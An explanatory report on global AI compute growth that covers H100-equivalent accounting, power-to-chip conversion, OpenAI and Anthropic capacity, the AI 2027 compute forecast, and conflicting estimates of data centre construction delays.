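# AI compute expansion: whether it can keep to schedule, and what power and financial markets reveal about who holds a lasting lead

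## How AI compute is measured, and what makes a lead in it last

AI compute is the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' requests. Both run on specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. The world's stock of these chips has been multiplying every year, and AI companies, their investors and most forecasts of AI progress assume that this growth will continue. That depends on chip factories, most of them in East Asia, on power lines and gas turbines in places like Texas, and on lenders. The same factors will largely determine which companies and countries have the most compute a few years from now.

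### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a group of buildings filled with racks of computers. A standard rack from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about ten kilowatts. Fans cannot remove enough heat from an AI rack, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outside the building.

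Outside the halls, a substation takes in power from the grid, and rows of diesel generators provide backup during outages. Some sites also have their own gas turbines. The cooling equipment is easy to see from above, so Epoch AI estimates a site's size by counting fans in satellite images. It estimates that this method gets within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

### Counting chips

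Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than number of chips, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. The unit is based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To calculate H100e, analysts take the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which suffice for most AI work) a chip can perform per second at its peak, divide it by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. One Amazon Trainium2 chip counts as about two-thirds of an H100e.

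The H100e measure counts only a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data, and how long it waits depends on its memory, the network that links it to other chips, and the software that divides the work among them. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The extra memory lets it run many models faster, yet both chips count as exactly one H100e. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* also points to systems in which one set of chips handles the memory-heavy phase of inference and another handles the arithmetic-heavy phase, which raises useful output without changing any chip's peak speed.

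The error can be large. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative index that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. So when two fleets use different chip designs, a gap of much less than a factor of two in H100e is weak evidence that the fleet with the higher figure can do more.

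### From megawatts to chips

Companies seldom publish chip counts and instead describe capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt would power roughly a million American homes. These figures can refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment itself can draw, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

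A single H100's share of a server draws about 1,275 watts. Network switches and other shared equipment bring the IT power to about 1,450 watts, and cooling and losses bring the facility power to between 1,740 and 2,030 watts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips themselves. These wattages are capacities, and actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

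OpenAI is the best worked example of converting power to compute. Its finance chief put the company's capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these year-end figures into chips by assuming that each year's new megawatts went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. An H100 provides one H100-equivalent (H100e) for 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports about 690 H100e. A chip in Nvidia's later GB200 servers provides 2.53 H100e for about 2,090 watts, or about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. For OpenAI's mix of chips, the estimate is 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, which gives a rule of thumb of 900 H100e per megawatt of IT power.

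Most of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that OpenAI meant IT power; if it meant facility power, the total drops to just over a million. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices at the time gives 1.64 million, which supports the IT power reading. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024 (506,000 from spending, 384,000 from power), so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

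The rule of thumb will also become outdated. Leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so applying the 2025 conversion rate to a gigawatt planned for 2028 will underestimate its compute in H100e.

### From announcement to operation

A project usually becomes public when a company announces a place, a size and a date, none of which is binding yet. The developer secures land, applies for permits and requests a grid connection, which engineers must study before approving. It then signs contracts for power, chips, transformers and loans, and often a lease with a tenant for the finished capacity. Crews clear the land, put up the buildings and install the cooling and electrical equipment. Once power is available from the grid or on-site turbines, technicians install and test the racks. The capacity counts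 as operating only when the chips are running.

Large sites go through the later steps hall by hall, so one campus can be partly operating, partly under construction and partly only planned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that announcements often leave this phasing unclear. The gaps between the stages are wide even when every project is on time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported contracts for about 3.1 GW at the end of 2025 and a little over 850 MW active. OpenAI pledged in January 2025 to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029, where "secure" refers to contracts, and ended that year with the 1.9 GW described above. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) repeats the pledge.

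Chips sold also outnumber chips in operation. Makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million were operating, assuming a chip enters service three months after it is sold. If the delay is six months, the estimate falls to 12 million. A short delay has a large effect because the stock was growing quickly. When a stock triples in a year, about a quarter of it is less than three months old.

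### Who runs the US power system

To get an electricity connection, a data centre developer normally applies to the local utility and signs a service contract with it. A utility delivers electricity to homes and businesses in its territory over wires that it owns, and in many states it also owns power stations.

A grid operator runs a region's high-voltage network. It continuously balances supply and demand, runs the markets where power stations sell their output, and studies how new plants would affect the network. Two of the largest are PJM, whose territory stretches from New Jersey to northern Illinois, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. In much of the Southeast and the West, utilities do this job themselves.

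A state regulator, in most states a public utility commission, approves the prices a utility charges and decides which investments it can charge customers for. When a data centre needs a new power line, the commission has the main say in how the cost is split between the data centre and other customers. A federal commission regulates wholesale markets, except in most of Texas.

How early a planned data centre affects electricity prices depends on regional market rules. ITIF's *Five concerns about AI data centers and what to do about them* explains that in some regions power stations receive a reservation fee based on forecasts of future demand, so an expected data centre can raise household bills before it is built. PJM sets these fees in an auction called a capacity market. In other regions, such as Texas, generators are paid only for the electricity they deliver.

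### The scarcest input sets the total

Chips, powered buildings and money are of little use without one another, so the scarcest of them, which economists call the binding constraint, caps the compute that a company can operate. Suppose that a company can obtain chips worth 500,000 H100e, has finished buildings with 300 MW of IT power, and can raise $19 billion. At 900 H100e per megawatt, the buildings can hold 270,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the full cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking, so the money pays for 500 MW, or 450,000 H100e. The company can therefore run only 270,000 H100e, and any more chips would sit unused. Another 100 MW of powered buildings would add 90,000, and a second 100 MW would bring the total to 450,000, where money would become the limit.

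The strict form of the rule holds only at a given moment. Over time, a company short of grid power can buy turbines, and one short of chips can pay more to move up the queue. A shortage at one point in the supply chain also spreads to the rest. Customers may stockpile chips they cannot plug in, but not indefinitely, so Epoch AI reasons that healthy chip sales are evidence, after the fact, that installation was not badly delayed.

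### What makes a lead last

A durable compute advantage is a lead in operating compute that persists after rivals have had time and money to respond. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, so a lead that would vanish within two years is only a head start. A lead that exists only because a rival has yet to raise funds does not count as durable either. A durable lead must therefore rest on something a well-funded rival cannot quickly buy.

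A company's present stock of chips is a poor basis for a lasting lead. If the stock triples every year, today's chips will make up a third of it in a year and a ninth in two, even if none fail. Chips also become outdated. For designs since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Where power limits expansion, old chips take up power capacity that newer ones would use more efficiently. The company that owns the chips is also not always the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 280,000 H100e in Memphis, from SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer.

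Faster growth can quickly overturn a lead in compute. In an invented example, Company A starts with 2 million H100e and multiplies its compute by 2.5 each year, while Company B starts with 1 million and multiplies its compute by 4. After two years, Company B has 16 million H100e and Company A has 12.5 million.

| | A (million H100e) | B (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 |
| After 1 year | 5 | 4 |
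| After 2 years | 12.5 | 16 |
| After 3 years | 31.3 | 64 |

A starts with twice B's compute, but B's grows by a factor of 4 a year and A's by 2.5, so B gains on A by a factor of 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 a year. B therefore catches up in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.6, or about 1.5 years, when each has about 7.7 million. If A had started with four times B's compute, it would have stayed ahead for only another year and a half. The growth rates matter far more. If B's compute only tripled each year, B would need almost four years to close the original twofold gap.

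The absolute numbers are more informative than the percentages. In the first year A and B each add 3 million H100e, which at the ratios above means about 3.3 GW of IT power and more than $120 billion apiece, so the gap between them stays the same. B passes A because in the second year it adds 12 million while A adds 7.5 million. B must therefore obtain 60% more new chips than A, and more new power, quite possibly from the same few suppliers. Friar writes that world-class compute "requires commitments made years in advance". If so, agreements signed before the first year begins will decide much of the second, and the two companies' contracts for chips, power and loans are a better guide to the winner than their chip counts.

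A company's present stock of chips matters only through the claims on future capacity that it helps to buy. Friar argues that compute brings in revenue, which helps to fund more compute. OpenAI's revenue and compute both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If Friar is right, the present stock deserves more weight, because a company with more chips today would find it easier to sign contracts for future capacity. But surging demand for AI would also make revenue and compute grow together, and Friar is an executive whose job includes raising money for chips.

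Growth like B's also has a limit. In a hypothetical case from Epoch AI, two leading developers hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world total. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the industry's total supply of chips and powered buildings.

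## The growth that forecasts and company plans require

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. A supplement estimates how much compute the world and its leading AI company would have each year. Enough time has passed to compare this schedule with chip sales and with the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic.

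### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to about 100 million by December 2027. This rate is the product of two trends. Dean expects chips of a given size to become 1.35 times as powerful each year, based on Epoch AI's historical data, and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. Dean gets the second figure by assuming that suppliers double their output of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit) every year, then dividing by 1.2 because both are becoming harder to make. After 2027, Dean expects limits on silicon wafer production to cut the growth in chip output to about 1.25 times a year.

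At the headline rate of 2.25 times a year, the stock would grow from 10 million to about 18 million in the nine months to the end of 2025, then to 41 million by the end of 2026 and 93 million by the end of 2027. Dean's table has 18, 40 and 100 million. Growth in his table is faster in the last year, partly because AI companies would by then be producing specialised inference chips.

The leading company's compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, faster than the world's, because Dean projects that its share of the total will rise by half each year. By the end of 2027, the company would have 15 to 20 million H100e and use about 10 GW. Dean bases the projections of supply and ownership on public information and treats them as largely separate from the scenario's story about AI capabilities. Compute could therefore grow exactly on schedule even if AI research still needed human researchers in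 2028.

### Chip sales against the forecast

Chipmakers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, slightly more than the 18 million in the forecast. Sales are the closest comparison because Dean also adds up chips produced. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation, which would put the world two to six months behind schedule at the end of 2025.

No full count for 2026 exists yet, so the table below starts from the 20 million and applies the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November. The estimate for chips in operation again assumes that a chip enters service three to six months after its sale.

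| End of year | AI 2027 forecast (million H100e) | Sold | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 12–16 |
| 2026 (extrapolated) | 41 | 52 | 32–41 |
| 2027 (extrapolated) | 93 | 135 | 84–106 |

So the world total seems to be roughly on the AI 2027 schedule, or three to four months behind it if installation is slow. The last row is much less certain than the one above it because it requires chipmakers to sell 83 million H100e in 2027 alone, about four times their total sales through the end of 2025.

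Dean's estimates of cost and power look too low. Dean expected spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, whereas Epoch AI expected it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Dean also estimated that all AI data centres would need 15 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, written when the count was a little over 15 million H100e, reports that the chips alone would draw more than 10 GW. Everything else in a data centre roughly doubles the power needed, so running all of them would take more than 20 GW. The rest of the schedule will probably also need more money and electricity than Dean allowed for.

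### Why published growth rates differ

Estimates of how fast AI compute is growing range from about 2.5 to more than 3 times a year, and the most recent ones are the lowest. Most of the difference comes from which years the estimates cover and whether they count new chips or all chips, so the lower figures do not necessarily show a slowdown.

The 3.3-fold estimate dates from early 2026, when Epoch AI fitted a trend line to quarterly sales since 2022, measured in H100e. Its 90% range is 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. Those years include 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI finds growth of only 2.5 times a year since 2024. The older data already showed this slower pace. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates add up to 0.92 million H100e for the first quarter of 2024 and 3.9 million for the third quarter of 2025, or growth of 2.6 times a year.

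Those rates apply to new chips per quarter. The stock of all chips sold tripled in 2025 to 20 million, so buyers must have added about 13 million that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, or 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million, which is 2.7 times its size at the start of the year. The stock's annual growth would then slow from 3 times to 2.7 times with no change in the growth of sales. Epoch AI's November figure of 2.6 is close to 2.7, so it is weak evidence that the expansion slowed in 2026. Epoch AI does see hints of further slowing in the quarterly additions, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, from which the company had recorded no sales by July.

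Other growth rates describe individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a factor of 1.6 from more chips and another 1.6 from better ones. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Companies can set such records by concentrating their chips in fewer places, so neither rate is a good guide to the world total.

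Dean's 2.25 is lower than all of these, so a scenario with an unusually early date for superintelligence rests on a fairly cautious assumption about chip supply.

### Where OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans stand

OpenAI's compute in H100e roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while its power capacity tripled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI reports that an internal OpenAI forecast puts the company's power capacity at "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 each year from 1.9 GW in 2025. OpenAI would then be slightly above Dean's figure of 10 GW for the leading company at the same date.

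OpenAI's current capacity is less clear. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. That forecast can be roughly checked against OpenAI's spending. Its $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 paid for an average of perhaps 1.25 GW, or about $13 billion per gigawatt a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. At the 2025 price, that would pay for an average of 3.8 GW over the year, and if capacity grew steadily, it would reach almost 6 GW in December. However, rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and if OpenAI paid that much more all year, it would end 2026 with only 4 GW. To reach 12 GW in 2027, OpenAI would need to double its capacity if it started the year with 6 GW, or triple it if it started with 4 GW.

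The usual figure for Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from an internal OpenAI memo. OpenAI has an interest in making its rival look small, and taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that it was using the gap as a selling point. But the figure does not look too low, since 1.4 GW is more than 70% of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. Its median estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

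Anthropic has since grown faster than OpenAI. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the price per gigawatt OpenAI paid in 2025, that would pay for about 3 GW. A total of 5 or 6 GW by December therefore seems high, unless Anthropic pays much less per gigawatt or brought a lot of capacity online late in the year.

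Plans for later years far exceed the capacity now running. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google and OpenAI, has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 GW of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 GW between them at the end of 2025. The partners have closed a first tranche of $35 billion for a 1 GW Anthropic deployment, which is already under way and amounts to at most a twentieth of the planned capacity. Epoch AI nevertheless judges in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that money is unlikely to be the first obstacle.

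In 2026 OpenAI also announced that it had met its 10 GW pledge, years before the 2029 deadline. Like the pledge, the announcement refers to contracted capacity, most of which cannot yet be running. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI had signed for 3 of the 10 GW in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. Even the fastest large sites take well over 90 days to build, and having all 10 GW in operation would have required a fivefold increase within months. The announcement shows that suppliers were willing to commit 10 GW to OpenAI, but OpenAI's plans for particular sites have changed repeatedly. It has pulled back from an expansion in Texas, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway.

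### How long the leading developers can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow their compute faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 80% or so, into which they can still expand, served Google's cloud customers, the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users, smaller AI developers and much else.

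If a group of companies starts with a share s of the world's compute and multiplies its compute by g each year while the world total grows by a factor of G, the group's share after t years is s × (g/G)^t. Epoch AI's illustration uses s = 20%, g = 4 and G = 3. The table sets the world stock at 100 in the starting year and also shows the share of each year's new chips that the two developers would have to obtain.

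| Year | World stock | Two developers | Share of stock | Share of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

The values in the last column reach the limit first. In the fifth year, only a twentieth of the new chips would be left for everyone else, including Google and Meta. Long before then, the two developers would be bidding against companies that own data centres and have their own uses for them.

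The limit comes sooner still if the world's compute grows 2.6 times a year instead of 3. Two developers that keep quadrupling would then go from 20% to 80% of it in a little over three years instead of almost five. The limit also comes sooner if more companies grow this quickly. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the world's operating compute if chips take three months to enter service, and 51% if they take six. If all five quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would hold all of it within about three and a half years starting from 38%, or two and a half starting from 51%.

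Dean's forecast also depends on the leading company having room to increase its share of the world's AI compute. Of the company's 3.4-fold annual growth, a factor of 1.5 comes from its rising share. If its share stayed constant, its compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, the same rate as the world's. So far OpenAI has gained share faster than Dean expected. A company that started with 5% at the end of 2024 and followed Dean's trend would have had 7.5% a year later, while Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at 10–15%.

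The main objection to the argument is that the industry's growth rate is not fixed. If the leading developers earn enough, their orders could speed up production for everyone, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI doubts that this could continue for long. Once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the industry's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require total investment to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, the leading developers' compute would keep growing, but only at the industry's rate from around the end of the decade.

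### What slower growth would do to capability forecasts

The best attempt to quantify the consequences is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute for research and training also grew exponentially.

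Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, so that Y = F(A × C). The second covers how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Because β is positive, the percentage rate of improvement falls over time if E stays fixed. Steady algorithmic progress therefore requires E to keep growing, and in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A slowdown in compute slows AI progress both through smaller training runs and through slower improvement in algorithms. If the time horizon has grown steadily because compute has, their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of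 the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the compute differs. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

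The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

The delay is as long as seven years because the milestone lies far beyond the point where growth slows. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 on the old trend takes two years instead of one and arrives in 2030. A milestone due at the start of 2032 takes eight years instead of four and arrives in 2036. Systems reach 80% reliability later than 50%, so more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. The result therefore depends heavily on when the slowdown begins and how severe it is. OpenAI's projections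 provide little information about the years after 2030, so Whitfill and colleagues extended the last growth rate to cover them.

The same model can be used to estimate how much progress would slow once the spare share is used up. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate. If that continued, the horizon would double every six months for a developer that quadrupled its research compute every year. If research compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead, doubling would take almost nine months, and a 32-fold increase in the horizon would take 3.6 years rather than 2.5. Research compute may grow more slowly than total compute, since serving users also takes chips. Research took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the split was roughly even.

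All of this excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the compute available for experiments limits research, so adding researchers, human or AI, doesn't speed it up. In an appendix, they let research labour contribute too. The delay stays the same if labour growth slows along with compute growth, and shrinks if labour keeps growing.

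Events in 2026 have not tested the seven-year figure, because the slowdown in OpenAI's projections was not due until about 2028. Early in the year, capabilities were still close to the old trend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold gain, compared with the 3.3-fold gain that a seven-month doubling time would produce in a year.

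The assumption about research labour has become harder to defend. Epoch AI found that by October the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers were using was doubling roughly every month. Spending on agents is an input and does not show how much faster algorithms improved as a result. Still, a large and growing supply of AI labour would make the delays shorter than in the model. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, a continuation of recent trends and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030, and name AI-assisted research as a possible cause of an acceleration. The seven-year figure is best read as an estimate for a world in which AI agents do little to speed up AI research.

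If every new data centre opened six months late and growth then continued as before, compute would reach each level six months later, and in this model the capability milestones would be delayed by about the same amount. Delays that lengthen with each round of construction are more serious because they lower the growth rate.

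## Whether data centres are being finished on time

Developers of AI data centres often miss the opening dates they announce, but research firms' 2026 estimates of the delays seem to contradict one another. Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the year's projects to be delayed, and SynMax judged about 40% of American sites to be at risk of delay. SemiAnalysis replied that its forecast for the largest cloud companies had changed by about 1% in six months.

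### How outsiders track construction

Public information about data centres is often incomplete, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts therefore combine satellite images with permits and company statements. Epoch AI assumes that a building will start running about 150 days after it gets its roof, unless later images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing. The dates are approximate because sharp images are sporadic and coarser ones arrive about every three days, weather permitting.

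Epoch AI sometimes estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, but the true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. The estimates were very close in the two cases Epoch AI could check. The method doesn't work at New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, because the buildings draw in outside air and have no chillers to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses roofs, generators and permits instead. Its latest figure, 1,037 MW of IT power in October 2026, is a projection from images taken in June.

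Permits and building filings list sizes and completion dates well in advance, but the dates are plans. A state filing scheduled the fourth building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for completion by March 2026, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the building began operating in late May.

Infrared video shows more directly which halls are in use, because running computers give off heat. In August 2026 a drone filmed Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, where many of the computers sit in large weatherproof tents. The roof vents were bright on four of the six tents (67%), and turbines making up 69% of the capacity of the power station next door were running, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Such checks are useful because buildings that look finished can be idle. In early September Epoch AI still listed 493 MW at Prometheus for May, but it has since cut that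 figure to 368 MW.

Company statements can be the most exact evidence, but some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power and others when its chips are working. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says the developer of the Abilene campus finished the first two buildings in a record 12 months, by September 2025. Epoch AI thinks that only one was fully running by then and that the second followed in December. In April 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* had estimated the site's facility power at 0.6 GW, and halved that estimate after Oracle's post.

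Epoch AI counted enough chillers in images of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX later confirmed this estimate in a company filing, reporting about 210 MW for the first group of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. But when Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached 1 GW, the visible equipment could cool only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

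### Three estimates of delay

Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy and infrastructure projects, tracks 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open worldwide in 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of this showed no sign of construction in February, and that a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. On those numbers, as much as two-thirds of the capacity should have been late. The forecast that 30–50% would be late therefore seems to assume that some sites were further along than they looked or would be built unusually fast.

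Latitude Media reports that 26% of the 110 projects Sightline counted for 2025 were delayed. Developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). If those count as late too, the 2025 share was 36%, which is within the range Sightline forecast for 2026, so these figures are weak evidence that delays are becoming more common.

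In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that about 40% of US data centre projects due that year were likely to be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The report used data from SynMax, whose satellite monitoring service, Vulcan, records when crews clear the land and put up the first structure, then estimates an opening date from how long earlier projects took. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* adds that work had not begun on 60% of projects due in 2027. Construction executives blamed permits, local opposition and shortages of power, equipment and workers, especially electricians and pipe fitters. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary building for OpenAI, all said their sites were on schedule.

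Some official dates were never plausible. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* lists one building due to open on 30 June 2026, though crews only started clearing the land in March. SynMax expects it to open in December 2027. The paper also lists a building that seems to be running seven months early. Elsewhere, SynMax raises the concern that companies use 2027 as a placeholder, since land clearing has not begun at many sites with that date.

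SemiAnalysis sells cloud companies, chipmakers and investors a model that it says covers more than 5,000 data centres (*Datacenter Industry Model*). In the company's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) similarly argue that lists like Sightline's are full of projects that had no chance of opening in 2026. One developer promised a 5 GW "Data City" with 300 MW running that year, but satellite images show no work at the site. SemiAnalysis expects such projects to open in 2028 or later. It considers a project past the riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of land, a power source and permits.

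The headlines also differed from Sightline's estimate, which covered delays worldwide. TechSpot, for example, described it as the share of planned US data centres that would be "delayed or canceled".

### Matching what the firms count

| | Sightline Climate | SynMax | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Data centres over 50 MW due in 2026, worldwide | US projects due in 2026 | Large cloud companies' own North American capacity at the end of 2026 |
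| What it compares them with | Announced opening dates | Company guidance or dates from IIR Energy, an industry database | Its own forecast six months earlier |
| Result | 30–50% late | About 40% more than three months late | Forecast changed by about 1% |

These differences explain most of the conflict. Suppose developers announce 16 GW for a year, a forecaster expects only 10 GW of it to open, and 10 GW does. Then 38% of the announced capacity is late, but the forecaster has nothing to revise. SemiAnalysis's figure shows that its forecast was stable, which helps anyone predicting total compute, but it doesn't show that sites opened when their developers had promised.

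The 1% revision may also understate how much the forecast for new capacity changed. SemiAnalysis appears to be forecasting all capacity in place at the end of the year, including buildings finished long ago. If a quarter of that capacity were new in 2026, a 1% revision to the total would equal 4% of the year's additions. SemiAnalysis revised its forecast for data centres that developers build and rent out by less than 5%, which could be almost a fifth of the year's additions on the same assumption.

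The firms disagree about how much capacity was under construction. Sightline expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 GW of it being built. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, though some of that may have been for later years. Epoch AI's independent site-by-site figures add up to about 6.4 GW of new IT power in the United States between the end of 2025 and early September 2026, or about 8 GW of facility power, even though the sites on its list hold less than half of the world's AI compute. So Sightline probably missed some sites or classed them as unstarted when they were well advanced. Adding missed sites that opened on time would lower the share that is late.

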